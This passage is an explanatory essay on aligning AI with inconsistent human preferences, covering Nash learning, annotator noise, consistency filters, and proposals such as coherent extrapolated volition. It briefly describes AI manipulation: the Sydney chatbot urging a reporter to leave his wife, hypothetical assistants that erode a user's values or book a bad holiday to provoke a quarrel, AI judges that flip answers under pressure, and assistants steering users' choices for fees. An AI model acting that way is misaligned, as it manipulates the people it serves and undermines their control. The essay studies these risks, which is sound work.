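The two methods differ more when the cycle is lopsided. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20% rank them B, C, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A.

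| Answer | Average win rate | Place in the reward model's ranking | Share under Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | First | 20% |
| B | 40% | Third | 20% |
| C | 50% | Second | 60% |

A language model that maximised the score would always give A, although most people prefer C to A. Nash learning gives C most often. This isn't obviously better, since 40% of people rank C last and only 20% rank A last. But Nash learning has two advantages. Its mixture changes gradually as opinion shifts, while the top-scoring answer can change suddenly. Halpern and colleagues also report that, when people choose noisily by the Bradley-Terry formula, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is close to the smallest that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person.

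*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

### One person's cycle or everyone's

Everyone in that last example is consistent, and the cycle appears only when we combine their choices. Cycles can also arise when different attributes decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes. This can happen within one person, as with the renter.

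If a cycle comes from combining the preferences of consistent people, no individual has anything to correct. A developer could train a separate reward model for each group, and each would fit that group's preferences. If the cycle belongs to one person, such as the renter, a reward model trained only on her preferences would still give all three options the same score. Nash learning would give her a random option, and she would prefer another whichever she got. Choosing at random may be fair to three groups who disagree, but choosing the renter's flat that way doesn't reveal what she values.

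The percentages alone help only a little. The triangle inequality applies to groups as well as to individuals, so consistent people who never slip can produce a cycle in which 67% choose each option over the next, but not one in which 70% do. A developer could rarely measure such a small difference, and slips could explain it anyway.

Asking the same person about all three pairs would be better. In a related result, Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but that two comparisons per person can under certain assumptions.

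### How steady are the annotators?

These methods all assume that an annotator's click records a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by adapting the choice-blindness experiments that used photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

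One participant chose an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page then showed the rival answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen. Some people who didn't mention the swap still gave explanations that fitted their original choice. More direct evidence about the labels, from the same experiment, is that participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%.

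Wu also measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing some of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and training two reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved at 16.3% wrong labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. But with 10% of labels reversed, the usual measure, how often the model ranks a pair correctly, fell by less than one percentage point.

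Much of this happens because random errors shrink the differences between scores without reversing the ranking. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, which gives A a lead of 2.2 in the formula. If 16% of labels are wrong at random, only 77% of the recorded choices favour A, and the lead shrinks to 1.2. A is still ahead, so in principle the original preferences can be recovered.

Errors do much more harm when they fall mainly on close comparisons. The models learned almost nothing when Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score, but much of the signal survived when he reversed the 30% where they were furthest apart. We would also expect annotators to be least sure about close comparisons.

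Replacing people with AI judges did not solve the problem. Most of the 15 language models in a third experiment detected when the experimenter misreported their choice. But when he reported it correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. These models are older than today's strongest ones.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of children and past drinking. The analysis covers 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

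On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when they found the comparison difficult, considered more features, or took longer to answer.

The first of these patterns could still be simple noise, since small errors also matter most when two options are close. The link between inconsistency and slower answers is better evidence against carelessness, because careless people would probably hurry. But the link is modest, and among people who changed their answers often, those whose apparent priorities also shifted answered faster than the rest.

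Keswani and colleagues trained a small model of each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. People in the stable group also relied more over time on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, but their choices don't show which.

### What a consistency filter removes

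Dropping annotators who contradict themselves can change a group's judgments of harm. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They scored each person's inconsistency and split the group at the median. Removing the more inconsistent half changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the group stricter. Inconsistency therefore wasn't random error around a shared opinion.

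Some of the changed verdicts may simply come from asking fewer people. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, the majority changed for 17 requests when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

The measure is a bigger problem. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that person's ratings at random, and counted a low ratio as consistent. Suppose two annotators each rate one mild and one serious request in two themes.

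| Annotator | Privacy, mild | Privacy, serious | Self-harm, mild | Self-harm, serious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by theme | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Judges by seriousness | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1.5 |

The second annotator follows a clear rule but scores worse than random on the measure. A filter based on that measure could remove people who draw distinctions within a theme and keep people who treat every request about a dangerous subject as harmful. That might also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

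Repeated ratings are better evidence of inconsistency. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion. One person gave a reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including one in which an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have cared about both fairness and frankness. The classification relies on the researchers' judgement, but the two examples seem different.

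A filter that looks only at changed ratings removes both careless annotators and those whose values conflict. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators always call an answer harmful, and the other 40 call it harmful half the time. Removing the 40 raises the share of "harmful" ratings from 80% to 100%. If they were clicking at random, the filter has removed noise. But if they were torn between safety and free speech, it has removed evidence that the question is hard, and the reward model will learn to be more confident than many people are.

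The ratings are the same in both cases, so a developer who calls the changes noise is making a normative assumption. She could test that assumption by including easy comparisons, repeating some questions in different words, and letting people answer that they can't decide. She could also improve one option slightly, to tell indifference from a preferential gap. Asking for reasons would help less, because Wu's participants readily defended answers they had rejected.

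Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or discounting non-attitudes but keeping constructed preferences with caution, and they leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. It seems sensible to judge annotators by how consistently they answer easy questions. Someone who rates the same greeting differently each time has probably stopped reading. Someone who answers the easy kidney cases consistently and changes her mind only when four features favour each patient may be reporting her values accurately. If the developer excludes her, the reward model will learn about the hard cases only from people who had no trouble deciding them.

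## What an AI should aim at when a person's preferences conflict

A developer can keep the annotators who struggle with hard questions and train a reward model that reflects their doubts, but an AI system still has to decide what to do when one of them asks for help. Suppose an architect works 45 hours a week. Her AI assistant asks whether she would like help getting ahead in her career, and she agrees to a plan to work 50. If it had asked whether she would like help seeing more of her daughter, she would have agreed just as sincerely to a plan to work 40.

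Research on aligning AI with human values often gives no guidance on a case like hers. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on the subject and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. If an assistant took her preferences as its target, that target would change depending on how she was asked.

### Parts that want different things

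*The self-unalignment problem* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) describes a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a procedure that turns what the parts want into action. The architect has an ambitious part and a parental part, and her procedure seems to give more weight to whichever one the question brings to mind. If being aligned with someone means acting as every part of them wants, she isn't aligned with herself, and an AI that acted exactly as she does wouldn't be aligned with her either.

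Kulveit and Hadshar sort existing alignment proposals by how they deal with such conflicts, which the people behind the proposals rarely discuss.

| What the AI aligns with | What it would do for the architect | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The result of her own procedure | Carry out whichever plan she agreed to | It neglects the part that lost, and may win her approval by weakening that part. |
| The parts themselves | Find a better bargain between career and family than she has managed | It may override a decision she has made. |
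| Everything at once, in one large learned model | Learn her parts, procedure and beliefs, then probably run them all with more computing power | Some parts may gain influence just because they are easier to represent. |

For the first row, they imagine someone who asks an AI to make her more productive at work. The AI works out that she would work more if she stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, which also take up her attention. For the second, someone asks for a holiday destination to visit with her partner. After simulating years of her inner dialogue, the AI concludes that she really wants to leave him, and it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

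Bargaining between the parts has another drawback if they hold different beliefs. Andrew Critch proved that if several parties share a machine, and its policy can't be improved for one party without harming another, the policy must increasingly favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If the architect's ambitious side predicts promotions well and her parental side predicts her daughter's needs badly, her career would gradually count for more, for reasons unrelated to how much she cares about each.

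*The self-unalignment problem* also discusses Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a New York Times reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, which the chatbot gave him. When a person's preferences conflict, almost anything an AI does will satisfy one of them, so its developers need to decide in advance what it should aim at. Researchers have proposed at least five aims that would apply to the architect.

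### Imposing consistency in advance

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, distinguish two ways to choose the target for training a model. Empirical alignment bases it on how people are observed to behave, while prescriptive alignment bases it on axioms that people have written down beforehand. Rodemann and colleagues prefer prescriptive alignment because they think people are reasonably good at stating rational axioms but rather bad at acting on them.

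The architect's answers illustrate one of their reasons. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, and others favour the first or last item on a list. If she says yes to both questions out of habit, her answers misrepresent her, and collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct the error.

Developers already use prescriptive alignment. Anthropic trained models on written principles in "Constitutional AI", and DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to train its R1 model to reason. The main safeguard is that anyone can read the axioms and object to them. Rodemann and colleagues also recommend correcting models after deployment where possible, because it is hard to separate a bias introduced during training from everything else the model has learned.

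But consistency axioms do not settle the architect's question. Counting ties, there are 13 complete and transitive rankings of 40, 45 and 50 hours, and the assistant could satisfy description invariance with any of them. Inferring that the architect must already have one of these rankings would be an instance of Thoma's precision fallacy.

To get a single ranking, the developers would need a further rule, such as "protect the user's health" or "support the user's ambitions". Either could be a good rule, but people skilled with formal axioms may still disagree about which to adopt. The assistant would then be consistent because its developers had decided what should matter more to the user.

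### Extrapolating what she would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him, and in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

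This would settle some versions of the architect's conflict. She may want longer hours only because she thinks her firm promotes people who stay late. If it doesn't, her wish rests on a false belief, like Fred's. Or she may stay late because she envies a colleague, although she thinks envy is a bad reason to miss her daughter's bedtime. Yudkowsky describes a similar case in which Fred hates Steve and decides to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. Fred would be horrified by the idea if he hated Steve less, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants. In these cases, the person's own attitudes determine which wish to set aside.

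Yudkowsky uses three measures for harder cases. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain that wish to the person as she is now. The architect is muddled if she would resent either plan, and her spread is large if one good week at the office could reverse what she would conclude on reflection.

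His safeguards depend on these measures. When there is too much muddle and spread, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down. He also wants extrapolated wishes to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with them. By the same reasoning, the AI might warn the architect against resigning in a temper, but not choose her hours for her.

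The proposal is about humanity as a whole and may offer little guidance on how one person should spend a week. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that after enough reflection, nearly everyone might object to becoming paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. Choosing working hours seems more like choosing toppings. The article also advises against giving this goal to the first advanced AI anyone builds.

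The strongest objection is that reflection may have more than one possible outcome. *The self-unalignment problem* points out that appealing to the architect's meta-preferences, her preferences about which of her preferences should win, only moves the conflict to that level. She might end up ambitious and approving of her ambition, or a devoted mother who approves of being one, and either outcome would be stable.

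### Mahatma Armstrong

Even if every step of reflection looks like an improvement, the result may be something the person would have rejected. Stuart Armstrong illustrated this with a story about himself in *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), which he retold in a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute.

Armstrong wants to be more compassionate, so an AI works out what he would value if he were. That more compassionate Armstrong wants to be more compassionate still, so the AI repeats the process. His compassion spreads until he values insects as much as humans, and at the next step, rocks too. Finally, he gets rid of humans because they damage mountains.

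Each version of Armstrong approves of the next, but the first would be appalled by the last. Quinn's self-torturer similarly prefers each of his device's 1,000 settings to the one before, but would rather return to the start than stay at the last.

The architect could drift in either direction. Suppose she wants to be slightly more dedicated to her work, which means working one more hour a week, and each improved version of her wants the same. After 30 steps she works 75 hours a week. If the AI instead starts from her wish to be a slightly more devoted mother, and each step takes away an hour of work, she ends up working 15. She has both wishes, so the AI's first step determines where she ends up.

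Yudkowsky replied to the story by imagining an AI that accepts it as an example of what not to do, then asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Commenters disagreed about which step it was. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to preserve anyone's values, and another chose the last, because only that step is plainly wrong.

A third commenter denied that the first Armstrong should have a veto at all. An eighteenth-century man might have refused to give Black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. That conclusion would have appalled him, but he would have been wrong to reject it. So a person's horror at where her reflection leads is some evidence, but not proof, that her reflection went wrong.

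In the interview, Armstrong says the mistake was failing to tie the later selves back to the starting point. He suggests aiming for what he would think good and what his idealised self would also think good, and so on. The architect might then stop at 55 hours, because her present self would object to 60. This would protect her from extreme drift, but it would also preserve the eighteenth-century man's prejudices. One commenter suggested a compromise: limit extrapolation to two or three steps at first, and let the improved person change the limit. That would allow some growth, although the number of steps is arbitrary.

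Armstrong also worried about procedures that lead very different people to the same few end points, because the result would then depend more on the procedure than on the person. A commenter replied that there may be only a few good end points. If every overworked parent ended up wanting a 38-hour week, we would need to know why before deciding whether the AI had discovered something about parents or imposed that preference on them.

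The order in which people learn things could matter too. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* observed that an AI can't tell someone everything at once, and that a hundred heartwarming stories would have a different effect from a hundred stories about people treating each other badly. The architect might reflect differently if she first heard from parents who regretted missing their children's early years than if she first heard from people who regretted giving up their careers. Knowing about this effect would help her correct for it, but there could still be more than one conclusion she might settle on.

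Armstrong called his example "purely illustrative", and it shows only that such drift is possible. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's full proposal than to simply repeating one wish. Getting rid of humanity is very distant from anything Armstrong now wants, so the full proposal would give that wish little weight. Smaller changes are harder to guard against. At 55 hours a week, the architect would fully understand her new values and could explain them to her present self.

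### Leaving the gap open and asking her

The assistant could instead accept that she has no ranking of the two plans and let her decide. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a general AI should not have a utility function, partly because some objectives are independent and irreducible to one another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, studies when an AI trying to help someone will let that person decide.

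In one game, an AI assistant can act, do nothing, or propose an action that the person may allow or block. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that cutting an architect's hours would be good for her (worth +10) and a 40% chance that it would be bad (worth −10). Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. The value of asking depends on how often she makes the wrong decision.

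| How often she decides wrongly | Value of asking her | Value of acting without asking | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 2 | Asks |
| 30% of the time | 3 | 2 | Asks |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 2 | Acts without asking |

In this example, the assistant asks only if it thinks she is more likely to be right than it is. If it were certain what was good for her, it would gain nothing by asking. Benavoli and his co-authors prove more generally that unless the person is perfectly rational, the AI will stay under her control only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants.

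They also prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the AI, because she may choose differently each time. The architect would look to the assistant like the person in the last row, so it would stop consulting her. If it could represent a preferential gap, it would not count her inconsistent answers as mistakes.

Their proposal therefore has two safeguards. The AI is uncertain about what she wants, and she can say that she can't compare the options. They add a third by ranking an instruction to shut down above everything else, so no benefit from finishing a task could outweigh it. If Thornley is right about completeness, gaps in such a system's preferences needn't make it easy to exploit.

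However, a system that respects every gap may do very little. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make this objection to a related rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues. Under that rule, an AI may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose the architect's two sides judge the assistant's options like this:

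| What the assistant could do | Ambitious side | Parental side |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a 50-hour week | +3 | −3 |
| Plan a 40-hour week | −3 | +3 |
| Automate her timesheets | +1 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two options pass. Automating her timesheets would help, but once the assistant has done everything that both her preferences favor, it can only leave her at 45 hours, which neither preference favors most. Asking her to decide avoids this, but her answer depends on how the assistant words the question.

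### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. A narrow system would follow the norms of its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards, and that these should differ between systems. They also deny that a rational agent has to be coherent across every situation, so in their view an AI can follow sensible norms in each role without having a single utility function.

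A good human assistant would help the architect with the 50-hour plan if she asked for it, but would mention that last week she had wanted her evenings free. He wouldn't secretly fill her diary, even if he had concluded that she was ambitious at heart. An AI assistant can follow these norms without knowing how much her career matters to her compared with her daughter, and checking that it follows them might be easier than checking that it has inferred her values correctly.

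Negotiated norms can limit what an AI does to people even when it is wrong about what they want. For example, a norm against deception would apply whichever plan the person preferred.

But norms for each role do not settle conflicts between roles. Suppose the architect's firm provides one assistant and her family uses another. The firm's assistant schedules a client meeting for Friday afternoon, and the family's assistant books a trip to the lake for the same time. Both assistants have followed the norms for their roles, but the architect still has to choose between the meeting and the trip.

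The negotiations may also be unequal. Her employer has a stake in the workplace assistant and probably more influence over its design than she does. Smart and colleagues warn that as developers replace human annotators with AI judges, people may lose ways to contest the values in these systems. A standard everyone supposedly agreed on could then mainly reflect the values of the developer or the employer.

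### Helping her to form a preference

Kanwal and Tran hold that people form many of their preferences while interacting with the world, including with AI, so they treat the architect's preferences as something the assistant will help to change. In their model, what she wants next week depends on what she wants and believes now, the state of the world, what the assistant does, and how it presents information and asks questions. They want the assistant to improve her well-being within five limits.

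| Limit | What it requires | How it might apply to the architect |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values stays below a set level. | The assistant helps her plan without setting her career against her family. |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she doesn't much regret how things went. | After a year, she approves of how her hours changed. |
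| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have become under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. | The assistant does not turn her into a different person. |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind her preferences don't become less accurate on average. | It doesn't exaggerate the hours that a promotion takes. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open. | It suggests trying a plan for a month before she changes her contract. |

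This proposal has the most detailed safeguards of the five, and they address the possibility that the assistant will change what she wants. But several of the limits are weaker than they look.

Their own example of inner coherence is someone who pursues income to support a family but works so much that family life suffers. They suggest revising the goal of earning more so that it serves the family again. That works if the architect wants the money only for her daughter, because her attitudes put the family first. If she also loves designing buildings, neither commitment serves the other, and inner coherence doesn't favour either. The assistant could also reduce the conflict by gradually making her care less about one of the two commitments.

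Reflective endorsement may also fail to settle which plan to follow, because she might endorse either one afterward. After a year of 50-hour weeks, she might be proud of her new project and glad she took it on, while after a year of 40-hour weeks, she might be close to her daughter and glad of that.

Bounded influence prevents the assistant from changing her preferences too much. Suppose that without the assistant she would have come to prefer 44 hours, and that the limit is three hours either way. The assistant could then lead her to prefer anything from 41 to 47 hours, so it could still get her to work more or fewer hours than the 45 she works now. Kanwal and Tran also intend to limit how fast her preferences change, but their formula limits only how far they are from the baseline at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of three hours.

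They acknowledge much of this. They say alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes in preference count as improvements, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Their framework makes these decisions explicit but does not settle them.

### When the assistant settles the question

If the architect had a settled preference for 40 hours and the assistant talked her into 50, we could say she ended up with a plan she liked less. But if her values permit either plan, we can't detect steering from the result alone. We have to look at how she arrived at it, including which questions the assistant asked and in what order, and at who benefited from her answer.

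Her later satisfaction would not help much in judging what she had wanted. Psychologists have found that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, and to like the rejected one less. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. So if the assistant happens to ask about her career first, she may choose the 50-hour week and then come to prefer it because she chose it. Her satisfaction would then look like evidence that the assistant had understood her all along.

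A company could also profit from her indecision. Suppose it charges £5 each time its assistant redesigns her week. On Sundays the assistant asks about her daughter and sells her the 40-hour plan, and on Wednesdays it asks about her career and sells her the 50-hour plan. After four weeks she has paid £40 for eight redesigns and made no progress towards either goal. She agreed to every redesign, as the coffee drinker agreed to every trade, but here the seller only has to reword a question. The company would lose this income if she made up her mind, so it has a reason not to help her decide.

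This can happen without anyone planning it, because a system that learns from users' approval may find out by trial and error which questions people tend to say yes to. Armstrong makes a related point in the Future of Life Institute interview. He says that with enough pressure his preferences could become almost anything, including a Nazi's, and concludes that we have to judge possible future preferences by criteria we hold now. The architect's present criteria would rule out extreme results but allow both of her plans.

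It is less clear how strongly AI systems influence people in practice. In a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing the emotional content of people's news feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts, but only by about one word in a thousand. Giving up Facebook altogether had broader effects. People who did so in a randomised study before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Rodemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. The models may have influenced them, but people may also answer differently in a conversation than in a survey.

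These studies did not test whether an AI can settle a conflict like the architect's. The Facebook result suggests that small changes to what people see need not affect any one person much. But small effects could matter if they all go the same way. Research on creative work has found that generative AI improves what individuals produce while making their work more alike. If millions of undecided parents used an assistant that always asked about their careers first, many of them might work more as a result, although none could identify a moment when it had misled them.

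Some precautions would make this kind of steering less likely. The assistant could ask the architect both questions, vary their order between users, and show her the two answers side by side. Its developers could charge the same fee whether or not she changes her plans. Auditors could check whether users who got the questions in different orders ended up working different hours. If they did, the order would have determined some of their decisions, which no single user could have seen.

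The architect may still ask the assistant what it thinks she should do. It could give her its opinion and its reasons, and make clear that it is recommending one of several plans that would fit what she cares about. She might be glad she followed the advice, but the assistant should not claim to have found out what she really wanted.
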